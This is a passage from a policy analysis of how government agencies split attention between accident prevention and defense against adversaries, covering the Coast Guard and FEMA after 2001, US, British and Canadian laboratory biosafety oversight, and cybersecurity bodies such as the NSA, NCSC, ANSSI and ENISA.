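Coast Guard officials gave several reasons why results had held up. They had received fewer distress calls, perhaps because security worries kept some people from boating. Boats on security patrol were sometimes closer to an emergency and could reach it sooner. Police and fire departments had also taken over some rescues. If these explanations are right, some of the missing hours were not needed, and the security patrols helped with accidents. But the Coast Guard had no data on the rescues that local services handled, and GAO concluded that it could not say with any assurance why results had held up.

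Some of the measures could also make performance look better than it was. Crews could count only the foreign fishing boats they noticed, so fewer patrols might have led to fewer recorded incursions even if just as many boats came in.

The effect is most uncertain for marine safety and environmental protection, the missions closest to ordinary accident prevention. Inspectors who examined ships or responded to oil spills often worked without a boat or aircraft, and the Coast Guard did not track most of their time. Officials acknowledged that effort had moved from this work to port security, but could not estimate how much. Headquarters had also allowed units to inspect some vessels less often and skip lower-priority boardings. GAO had not yet seen harm from this, but fewer inspections might take years to affect accident figures, and the comparison covered only two years after the attacks.

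Cuéllar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, was more worried about this side of the Coast Guard, which also protects the hundreds of thousands of people who work on the water. Cuéllar argued that new missions, budget changes and the reorganization were limiting the Coast Guard's regulatory work. The missing records make that claim difficult to check. Similarly, a later GAO review found that the added security duties had affected what the Coast Guard's boat stations needed to be ready, but the extent was unknown.

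### What did the merger add to the effect of the attacks?

Most of the measured shift at the Coast Guard began before the merger. Drug patrols had already fallen to 78,002 hours in fiscal year 2002, which ended five months before the Coast Guard changed departments. That drop made up about 84 percent of the total decline in patrol hours by the end of 2003. GAO told Congress in 2003 that the Coast Guard's priorities had shifted "suddenly and dramatically" after the September 11 attacks, while it was still outside the department, and that it had since begun restoring some of its other work. Defense readiness work then grew in 2003, mainly because the Coast Guard sent ships and boats to the war in Iraq, a deployment unrelated to its new department.

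Other agencies reacted the same way. Before the merger, the head of the Customs Service, Robert Bonner, told the *New York Times* that terrorism took up 98 percent of his attention. President George W. Bush had also created a White House office for homeland security. *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention* (May and Workman, 2009) notes that the office's job was to focus federal agencies on terrorism. Its director, Tom Ridge, had direct access to the president, but *Advisors, Czars and Councils* (The National Interest, 2002) reported a near-consensus among Washington veterans that he lacked the leverage to do the job. The article still opposed centralization. Without a merger, agencies would still have been under strong pressure to focus on terrorism, though perhaps with less power to enforce it.

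*Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) is the most direct study of how the reorganization affected attention. It develops a theory of how an agency's organization of attention affects its response when politicians suddenly change priorities, and illustrates the theory by tracing federal agencies' attention to terrorism, which gained prominence in the 1980s and 1990s and became dominant after 2001. The new department concentrated authority over terrorism at the top. This promised its leaders control over the content and speed of policy, but they could attend to only so much, and their actual control was narrow. May and colleagues call this the paradox of issue attention.

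The paradox suggests how a merger could harm disaster work without anyone deciding to neglect it. The head of an independent FEMA can settle a question about flood planning while other agency heads deal with terrorism. If the same secretary has to settle both questions, one will be delayed, and after a major attack it will probably be the one about floods. Security work can also suffer, because the secretary may not have time for every question about terrorism either. However, May and colleagues offer the case as an illustration of their theory. Their history of attention shows when it rose but not how much it would have risen without the department, so it cannot separate the effect of the merger from that of the attacks.

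Comparing FEMA with the Coast Guard helps a little more. Both joined the same department in the same month. During Katrina, the Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people and won wide praise, while FEMA became a symbol of failure. Being in a counter-terrorism department was evidently not enough to ruin an agency's response to a natural disaster. The Coast Guard had kept its own command, boats and crews, and its budget had grown. FEMA had lost control of most preparedness grants, and its director now reported to the department's secretary. The law that created the department also protected the Coast Guard's structure and missions, while FEMA got comparable protection only after Katrina. But the two agencies had different tasks in the storm, and crews who rescue people every day may cope better with a disaster than an agency that mostly coordinates others.

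The Coast Guard's larger budget also fits poorly with the argument by Cohen and colleagues that politicians used the merger to deprive older duties of money. FEMA fits the argument better, although it could equally have lost its preparedness role because of a belief that terrorism specialists should run terrorism grants.

The merger changed who influenced FEMA's spending. Before it, states with members of Congress on FEMA's oversight committees received more disaster money. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that this advantage had disappeared in the years between the merger and Katrina, though states that mattered politically to the president still received more disaster declarations. This is evidence that a new reporting line can affect decisions, in this case by weakening one kind of favoritism, but it does not show whether relief improved or got worse.

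Both agencies' priorities changed again while they were still in the department. In a review of the period, the Rockefeller Institute concluded that the administration's actions from 2001 to 2006 had undermined the civilian system for handling disasters, but that by 2008 others had moderated and partly blocked the change. FEMA was still part of Homeland Security at the time.

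## What do biosafety and biosecurity offices show?

Congress set up US oversight of the most dangerous germs to keep them away from terrorists, and the same officials then also had to prevent laboratory accidents. This is the reverse of what happened at FEMA and the Coast Guard, older agencies that took on more counter-terrorism work after 2001.

Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental infections and releases of germs, for example with ventilation that keeps a virus from drifting out of a room. Biosecurity means protecting germs, and sensitive information about them, from theft and misuse, for example by checking the backgrounds of new employees. A locked door serves both purposes. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Those at levels 3 and 4, called high-containment laboratories, handle germs that can cause serious or deadly infections.

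### A list drawn up against terrorism

In the mid-1990s, someone in the US illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded with a 1996 anti-terrorism law that required the health department to list dangerous germs and toxins and regulate their transfer between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended these controls to anyone who kept or used a listed germ or toxin.

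The Federal Select Agent Program enforces the rules. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees germs that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten animals and plants. A laboratory that wants to work with a listed germ must register, submit its staff to an FBI risk assessment, write both a security plan and a biosafety plan, and allow inspections. At the end of 2016, the program had 276 registered laboratories.

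The list had 66 entries in March 2017. When deciding whether a germ that threatens people belongs on it, the health secretary must consider how badly it harms them, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist. These criteria would suit a list of accident risks equally well. But since 2012 the program has also had a top tier, with stricter physical security, for the 13 germs and toxins that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

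A short list makes sense for security, because guards and background checks are expensive and few germs would make effective weapons, but less so for preventing accidents, which can happen with any germ. West Nile virus, for example, is not on the list, although some laboratories handle it in high containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has separate rules for genetic engineering at institutions that receive NIH money. A privately funded laboratory studying an unlisted natural germ could fall outside both systems. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* quotes GAO's 2009 finding that "no single regulatory agency has specific responsibility for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories".

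The number of these laboratories was growing at the time. GAO's 2009 report, *High-Containment Laboratories*, traced the growth to the anthrax attacks, which led the government to seek new medicines and vaccines against biological weapons. Government, universities and companies all built laboratories, at first without a national strategy. GAO also found that no agency was responsible for assessing their combined risk. If every laboratory has the same small chance of a serious accident each year, doubling the number of laboratories doubles the average number of accidents. Spending on adversary defense had therefore increased the need for accident prevention, and the law aimed at terrorists covered only part of that need.

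### What the inspectors checked

For its 2017 audit, GAO brought together 18 experts and interviewed staff at 18 registered laboratories. The experts generally agreed that the program had focused more on security than on biosafety because it began as a response to terrorism. Many experts and laboratory staff complained about the time inspectors spent counting vials and reviewing inventory records. Some described inspectors checking that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert".

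Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, when reporting became compulsory, and the recent high-profile incidents had all been accidents. The security rules could have prevented thefts, but the experts doubted that counting vials had done so, because a thief could take a little from a vial without changing the count.

Senior APHIS officials gave GAO two reasons for the emphasis on security. They said that the program had a mandate to focus on security, and that moving too far toward biosafety could mean losing the goals Congress had created it for. They also said that security was much easier to inspect. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but cannot easily tell whether staff handle germs safely day to day.

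The second reason fits the theory that agencies favor work they can measure. It also explains the vial counts better than the mandate does, because an agency trying only to stop theft would have little reason to spend hours on a check that a thief could easily defeat.

The officials also argued that each laboratory should choose the biosafety practices that suit it and take responsibility for them. Canada's regulator relies on laboratory staff in a similar way, so this division of labor does not by itself show neglect.

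Inspections followed the security mandate more closely than hiring did. Most inspectors had advanced degrees, and many had doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. The main problem was a shortage of staff. In August 2017, seven of CDC's 51 inspector positions were vacant, and APHIS had only 11 positions. At one point, APHIS gave a security specialist the extra job of inspecting ventilation systems. In 2016, about 27 percent of CDC's inspection reports took longer than the 30-day target, which can delay fixes to safety problems.

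It is hard to say that security crowded out biosafety here. GAO did not report how inspectors divided their hours between the two missions, and the inspectors' checklists included biosafety, training and incident response. Congress had created the program for security, so it had no older biosafety mission that could shrink. Its inspections may well have increased biosafety work at registered laboratories, even if security took the larger share.

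Secrecy hindered accident prevention more directly. For security reasons, the program did not tell the public or other laboratories where registered laboratories were, which germs they held or how they had broken the rules. Many laboratory staff wanted to hear more about accidents elsewhere so they could avoid repeating them. When the program held a workshop for the laboratories' safety and compliance officials in December 2016, some participants said they had never had a chance to compare lessons.

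### Did the focus on security lead to the 2014 accidents?

CDC, which ran the larger half of the program, had three accidents in 2014. It investigated a possible exposure of staff to anthrax, the shipment of a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus, and a possible exposure to Ebola virus. In July, CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials while it reviewed its procedures, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The same month, NIH discovered smallpox vials that had sat for decades in a storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. A year later, the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

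Some of GAO's experts thought that the program had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that the laboratories were responsible for checking those procedures.

The available records support the experts. Laboratories sometimes treat a germ to make it harmless so that others can study it, and the treatment sometimes fails. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many such failures had occurred from 2003 through 2015. Program officials could say, however, that laboratories had reported no thefts over nearly the same period. GAO recommended changing the program's reporting forms to identify failed treatments.

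Another plausible explanation is that the program was reluctant to punish its own agency, which could also happen at a regulator with no security mission. CDC was partly inspecting itself. APHIS was supposed to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories from 2012, but CDC inspectors still took part because they knew more about human diseases. Enforcement was also uneven. From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. It also failed to refer two 2014 incidents at the health department's own laboratories to the department's inspector general, although it had referred other laboratories for similar failures.

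The criticism of security checks does not apply to the smallpox vials. Someone might drop or steal a forgotten stock of smallpox, and better inventories reduce both risks, provided that the inspectors know which storage rooms to look in.

The security mandate probably made the program slower to look for handling errors, but it did not prevent reform. After the accidents, two expert committees recommended 33 actions at the White House's request, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023). In January 2017, the program began requiring laboratories to prove that their treatments made germs harmless.

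GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017 and now lists all of them as implemented. CDC and APHIS now lead inspections of each other's laboratories. They agreed to share information on common violations and equipment failures, and developed joint training for inspectors. By September 2020, the program was also scheduling inspections by risk, using one score for features such as a laboratory's size and the germs it holds, and another for its past violations. These scores rank laboratories, but GAO had asked the program to identify which activities were most dangerous. A laboratory with a clean record could still have a risky procedure that no inspector had questioned.

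### Britain and Canada started from accidents

Britain and Canada began overseeing laboratories after disease outbreaks, and regulators in both countries prioritize biosafety. The comparison below draws on GAO's 2017 audit.

| | United States | Great Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted oversight | Plague bacteria bought by mail, then the anthrax attacks | Smallpox outbreak, 1978 | SARS outbreak, 2003 |
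| Main regulator | Select Agent Program, run by CDC and APHIS | Health and Safety Executive | Public Health Agency of Canada |
| Germs covered | 66 listed germs and toxins | All that endanger workers or the public | Thousands |
| Who handles security | The same program, with FBI checks on staff | A counter-terrorism office and the police | The same agency, with extra rules for a few germs |
| Vial counts | A frequent complaint about inspections | Not at every inspection | Not at every inspection |

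Britain assigns laboratory accident prevention and adversary defense to separate bodies that work together. The Health and Safety Executive, a workplace safety regulator that runs none of the laboratories it inspects, handles biosafety. It leaves biosecurity to the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, which works through specially trained police officers. The Executive shares information with this office, helps train the officers and joins them on some inspections.

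Britain has also merged some oversight, but it combined the regulation of animal and human germs. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in southern England. At the time, the environment and agriculture ministry, DEFRA, regulated animal germs, while the Health and Safety Executive regulated human ones. The government moved inspections of animal germs to the Executive in 2008 and licensing in 2015, leaving DEFRA with only policy. Officials and laboratory staff told GAO that the change had strengthened oversight and given laboratories a single agency to deal with. The leak had happened under an agriculture ministry, so a regulator can miss an accident risk even without a counter-terrorism mandate.

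Canada put biosafety and biosecurity under one law and, for most purposes, one regulator, though the Canadian Food Inspection Agency still handles some animal diseases. During the SARS outbreak, officials could not tell how many laboratories held samples of the virus because no law required laboratories to report them. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, requires licenses for work with thousands of germs. Licenses generally last one year for the most dangerous group, three for the next and five for the one below it. Work with a few germs also requires a security clearance.

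The unit that runs this system concentrates on biosafety, even though it is called the Centre for Biosecurity, so a merged mandate does not always favor security. Each of the three countries has priorities that match the kind of event that led it to act. Officials in Britain and Canada also told GAO that good biosafety takes care of many biosecurity problems.

Three countries are too few to prove that the first crisis determines a regulator's habits. Most of the information about Britain and Canada came from their own officials, and GAO did not compare accident rates. Broader oversight may be safer, but it spreads inspectors over more laboratories, many of them low-risk.

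### The 2025 order and the rules of 2026

US policy changed again on May 5, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It mainly covers gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a germ in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread, often to learn how to defend against it. This research concerns both accident prevention and adversary defense, because an altered virus could escape by accident and an enemy could copy the work. The order required agencies to pause or end funding for research it classed as dangerous. On June 18, NIH told institutions to review all their projects by June 30 (Elliott, 2025).

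The order came one day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the policy would have combined two reviews, one for research that others could misuse and one for work that could make germs more likely to cause a pandemic. The White House gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

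The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Review now depends on a judgment about what an experiment could produce rather than on a list of germs, so research with an unlisted germ can need review. One body must review every federal agency's borderline proposals. Its members must include experts in both biosafety and biosecurity, along with specialists in fields such as medicine, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The Select Agent Program and its list stay in place.

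A ban on an experiment prevents both accidents and misuse. But when borderline research goes ahead, the policy's examples of safeguards address security more than accident prevention. They include strong cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, controls on technology transfer and careful handling of publications. The list is not complete, and researchers must also ensure proper training.

The penalties could also affect accident reporting. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may count as dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize or report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. This gives them a strong reason to report work they recognize as potentially dangerous, but it also threatens those who honestly fail to recognize the danger.

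Allen Segal of ASM, a society of microbiologists, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make research safe instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted stricter rules feared that the new rules' vague wording would cause confusion.

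A month later, NIH (2026) issued a separate proposal on accident prevention, a draft policy that would extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, including natural germs that cause disease in people. Institutions would have to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory, infections that staff may have caught at work, and escapes that could endanger the community. The draft would close part of the gap that the Select Agent list leaves, but only at institutions with NIH funding. It also suggests that biosafety stayed on the government's agenda despite the attention to security in 2025 and 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was meanwhile reviving biosecurity work because of fears that AI could enable biological attacks, a danger that AI institutes also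 test models for.

### Should one agency do both?

Several groups want to go further and give both missions to a new national agency. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) proposes an independent agency to handle both accidental and deliberate biological incidents. The agency would take over the Select Agent Program and oversee research whether or not the government funds it. This would address two problems that GAO found, which are that no one is responsible for unlisted germs and that some agencies inspect their own laboratories.

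Texas A&M's Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) puts more emphasis on independence. Its proposed agency would be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes biological research. The agency would also let laboratories report incidents without punishment, to encourage them to disclose honest mistakes.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants an independent agency, but one that would serve as an "innovation hub" and partner with companies (NTI 2025). This could bring in people who know the newest technology, but it could also leave the agency supporting the industry it is supposed to restrain. Carrigan linked that combination of roles to worse performance.

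The main objection to creating a laboratory agency is political. Mauroni argues in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?* that Congress will not consolidate biodefense work because its members like to fund separate groups separately. Biodefense is broader than laboratory oversight, but the same interests could block a laboratory agency. Gillum and colleagues accept that creating one would be politically difficult.

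There are also practical objections to a new agency. Select Agent Program officials told GAO that being inside CDC and APHIS gave inspectors access to scientists, extra money and help in an emergency. A new agency would have to hire or borrow those scientists. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025) adds that laboratories differ too much for uniform rules, and that oversight depends on local biosafety staff who can interpret federal policy.

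Neither side has shown which mission a new agency would favor. It would probably inherit the Select Agent Program's inspectors, whose checklists and habits grew out of a law against terrorism. If organizational culture is as durable as Wilson believed, they might keep counting vials at the new agency. Canada's regulator, which also has both missions, avoided this partly because its law covers thousands of germs. Most of them have little appeal to terrorists but can infect the people who work with them.

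## What do cybersecurity agencies show?

Governments have combined cybersecurity missions in two ways. The US and Britain put the people who defend computers in the same agency as the people who break into foreign ones to spy. The European Union (EU) has one reporting system for serious network failures, whether the cause was a hacker, a flood or a bad software update. Only the EU system combines accident prevention with adversary defense. The US and British missions are both aimed at adversaries, but combining them shows how a smaller mission fares beside a larger, more secret one.

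### Fixing a flaw or keeping it

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in Windows that Microsoft does not know about (a zero-day). If the agency tells Microsoft, the company can fix the flaw for all its customers, including the foreign officials the agency wanted to spy on. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read those officials' email, but hospitals and banks at home stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. A larger budget would not remove this conflict, because the fix protects the agency's targets as well as its own country.

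The risk of keeping a software flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of them within a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within seven years is 1 − 0.943⁷, or about 34 percent. AI tools that search code for flaws have probably raised the rate since.

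Outsiders can also steal the tools an agency builds to exploit flaws it keeps secret. The Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used one Windows flaw for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool against computers whose owners had not installed the fix, disrupting at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

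US officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which intelligence agencies and civilian departments weigh the flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unpatched. The NSA, which perhaps has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, provides the secretariat.

### Three designs for the NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. More recently, it has also helped assess AI models. Until 2016, its spies and defenders worked in separate directorates, called Signals Intelligence and Information Assurance.

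In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA surveillance, President Barack Obama asked a five-member group to review the intelligence agencies. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended moving Information Assurance out of the NSA and making it a separate agency within the Defense Department, since it did not collect foreign intelligence. The group also wanted the government to get newly found software flaws fixed in almost every case, and to keep one secret only briefly, to gather important intelligence. Obama did not adopt the proposal to separate Information Assurance.

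In February 2016 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, instead merged both directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Rogers argued that strong organizational barriers had kept the two staffs apart. The case for merging rested on shared skills, since someone who knows how to break into a router also knows where its defenses are weak. Critics worried that companies would be less willing to discuss their weaknesses with defenders who worked alongside spies.

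In October 2019 Rogers's successor, Paul Nakasone, opened a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head, Anne Neuberger. The directorate remained inside the NSA and used the agency's foreign intelligence to protect military networks and weapons manufacturers. Three months later, the NSA announced that it had reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, the first time it had accepted public credit for such a report.

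The new directorate suggests that the NSA's leaders thought defense had become too hard to see within the merged organization. Outsiders cannot tell whether defensive work had declined, because the NSA does not publish its defensive staffing or budget from before and after each change. The best public figure is for the whole federal government. In 2017 Reuters reported that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offensive work, including spying. Rick Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, confirmed the figure and agreed that it was lopsided. Without a similar figure from before 2016, we cannot tell whether the merger contributed to the imbalance.

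The numbers on disclosed flaws have the same problem. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the US. It did not say how long it had used them first, and a flaw it exploited for years before disclosing would count the same as one it disclosed immediately.

Congress later required annual figures. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were disclosed after officials reconsidered cases from earlier years. The office did not know how many of the 39 had since been fixed.

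The government reports how many flaws it kept, and how many agencies excluded from review, only in a classified report to Congress, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Disclosing 39 flaws would show a strong priority on defense if agencies had submitted 40 for review, but the opposite if they had submitted 400. Zero Day also noted that the office should have published figures going back to 2018 but had released only those for 2023. Even complete figures since 2018 would start after the 2016 merger and combine the NSA's flaws with those of other agencies.

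### Britain and France

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016 inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The NCSC absorbed GCHQ's existing defensive arm and several smaller bodies, including the national computer emergency response team. It has its own chief executive, public offices and a brand for dealing with companies, while its staff can use GCHQ's secret intelligence.

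France keeps cyber defense separate from offense. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, founded in 2009, belongs to a secretariat under the prime minister and does no spying. The foreign intelligence service and the military carry out France's operations against foreign computers. A French government review in 2018 defended this separation, partly on the grounds that companies and citizens could trust a defender with no interest in leaving them exposed.

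| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main defender in this comparison | NSA Cybersecurity Directorate | NCSC | ANSSI |
| Works for a spy agency? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who weighs fixing against keeping a flaw | Several departments, with an NSA secretariat | GCHQ, with the NCSC in a leading role | No published procedure comparable to the other two |
| Public count of flaws kept | None | None | None |

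In 2018 GCHQ described how it decides whether to disclose the software flaws it finds. It discloses them by default, and the chief executive of the NCSC, its defensive arm, oversees the decisions, though exceptional cases can be escalated. In 2019 the NCSC reported BlueKeep, a flaw that let attackers take over older Windows computers remotely. Microsoft considered it dangerous enough to fix even in versions it no longer supported. A defender inside a spy agency can therefore get important flaws fixed, but published cases don't show which flaws the agency kept secret.

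ANSSI's independence may also keep it from hearing about flaws that spies find, whereas a defender inside GCHQ can argue for fixing them. France has tried to reduce this problem through a coordination center where ANSSI meets the military and the intelligence services. It is not publicly known whether they discuss every flaw at the center.

Neither model has obviously left defense short of staff. The NCSC began with about 700 people, and ANSSI grew from roughly 100 in 2009 to about 600 in the early 2020s, though the totals cover different work. Britain publishes only a combined budget for its three main intelligence agencies, so outsiders cannot compare the NCSC's share of GCHQ's money with what it might have received as a separate agency. The comparison still suggests that a defender within a spy agency benefits from having its own chief and public identity. The US returned to a similar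 arrangement in 2019, after three years without a separate defensive directorate.

### One report form for floods and hackers

In the EU, telecom companies have had to report serious "security incidents", including those caused by accidents, under rules that date from 2009. Companies report to national regulators, which send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA measures damage in lost user hours, so an outage that cuts off a million people for three hours counts as three million lost user hours.

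Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, counted 188 incidents from 26 EU members and two neighboring countries.

| Cause in 2024 | Incidents | Share of incidents | Lost user hours | Share of hours | Hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 31% | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 23% | 11.5 million |
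| Natural events | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 35% | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 11% | 12.3 million |

Accidents and natural events thus caused 92 percent of the incidents and about 89 percent of the lost hours. Physical attacks account for the whole malicious total in the last row, and hacking caused no measurable losses that year. Arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, deliberate cable cuts 61 million and cable theft 30 million.

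Faulty software updates caused far more lost user hours, 524 million in 2024 and 2,731 million in 2023, when they accounted for 70 percent of the year's total. ENISA classed some of the 2024 hours as system failure and the rest as human error. Lost hours vary greatly from year to year, but the ranking of causes by number of incidents is steady. From 2012 to 2024, system failures made up 65 percent of incidents, human errors 20 percent and malicious actions 6 percent.

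The reporting rules also leave a lot out. Regulators pass only the largest incidents on to ENISA. Most countries have lowered their thresholds in recent years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in reports is real. More importantly for adversary defense, regulators agreed to concentrate on outages, and 178 of the 188 reports in 2024 concerned one. An intruder who copies call records for a year without interrupting service adds no lost user hours. In 2024 US officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of several large US telecom companies, where they could collect records and listen to some calls. A similar break-in in Europe would barely affect ENISA's totals. So although the figures are good evidence about what stops phones from working, they are poor evidence about the total harm that attackers do.

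In October 2024 an EU law called NIS2 replaced the telecom rules with a duty that covers many sectors, such as energy, health and banking. ENISA explains that companies must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. In the early warning, they must state whether they suspect a malicious act. Using one form for accidents and attacks makes sense because often nobody knows in the first hours of an outage whether it was an attack.

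### A sudden rise in attacks

In ENISA's database for all sectors, malicious actions rose from 466 incidents in 2024 to 941 in 2025, while system failures fell from 753 to 447. However, system failures led to 187 million lost user hours in 2025, compared with 22 million for malicious actions. These categories overlap because an incident can have more than one cause.

*Incident Reporting* (2026), by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, warns against trusting the reversal. Lendl compares it to hospital statistics in which accidents had always caused most emergencies until, one year, violence caused half. Any statistician would first check whether the hospitals had changed how they reported. In Austria, companies' voluntary reports involve attacks much more often than their compulsory ones, so a rise in voluntary reporting could produce the same pattern. EU countries also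 introduced NIS2 at different times and may apply it differently. Lendl concludes that the figures are not yet fit for making decisions.

National figures support part of this explanation. In Belgium, reports rose by nearly 70 percent in 2025, to 635. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) attributes this partly to stricter rules and better detection, and partly to a real increase in hostile activity. Portugal, where telecom companies had been reporting for years, had no comparable reversal. The regulator recorded 87 telecom incidents in 2025, up 6 percent, and found that power cuts, including the April 28 blackout, and natural events were still the main causes, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026).

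Lost user hours are also an imperfect measure, because one incident can outweigh thousands of others. In 2022 malicious actions caused the loss of almost 13 billion user hours across all sectors, more than system failures did. About 12 billion of these seem to come from a single incident in public administration that affected about six million users for 2,000 hours. Ranking the dangers by lost hours would therefore put attackers first in 2022 but far behind in 2025.

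### Which dangers do the agencies warn about?

ENISA's warnings are almost entirely about attackers. Its annual threat assessment, published in September (ENISA, 2026), has chapters on cybercrime, state-linked hackers, foreign manipulation of information, politically motivated hackers, and the software flaws that intruders exploit, but none on equipment failure or human error. The most common activity it recorded, at 51.3 percent, was flooding websites with traffic to make them unreachable. That percentage cannot be compared with the 8 percent for malicious action in telecoms, because ENISA collected data only on hostile activity for the assessment.

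The agency repeated the emphasis in November 2026. It called the EU's threat level over 2025 and 2026 "substantial", citing geopolitical tension and AI (reported in Kitson, *European cyber security watchdog*, 2026). It also warned that AI was industrializing attacks and shortening the time before attackers exploit a flaw (reported in Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026).

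One of the largest computer failures on record was an accident that began on July 19, 2024, when the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software that monitors Windows computers for signs of intrusion. The update required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but Falcon had been given only 20, so it tried to read the missing one from a part of memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer instead of one program. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch, and the company sent this kind of update to all customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

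CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many needed a technician to repair them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

Cybersecurity agencies responded to the accident even though it involved no attacker. Britain's NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told the public that it was not an attack and warned that criminals were sending fake repair instructions. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, later called the outage a useful dress rehearsal for what China might do, a small example of how an agency can fit an accident into a threat model built around adversaries. But in October 2024 CISA, the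 FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency also published accident-prevention advice on releasing software safely, including trying updates on a small group of users first. The US Cyber Safety Review Board produced no report on the outage before the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Bias or good sense?

An agency should divide its attention according to how much harm its extra work can prevent, not just according to past damage. Suppose accidents cause 900 units of damage a year in a country and attacks cause 100. If a new team could reduce accident damage by 1 percent or attack damage by 20 percent, it would prevent 9 units by working on accidents and 20 by working on attacks. Telecom companies already know their own equipment and lose customers when it fails, so a public agency may have little to add to their accident prevention. It may have more to add against attacks,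 because an attack on one company can give useful warning to the next target, and the victim may not want to publicize it.

Past damage is a poor guide to future attacks, so low losses are not a reason to relax. Losses may be low because defenses are good, in which case cutting those defenses would bring the losses back. Outage figures also leave out most theft and spying. ENISA's focus on attackers in its warnings is therefore largely defensible.

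Leaving faulty updates out of the main threat assessment is harder to excuse, because it gives readers an incomplete picture of what is likely to stop their systems. Faulty updates have been among the main causes of both system failures and human errors since 2012, and a single supplier's mistake can reach thousands of organizations in minutes, much as an attack through that supplier would. A public warning could help, because customers cannot see how carefully their suppliers test updates.

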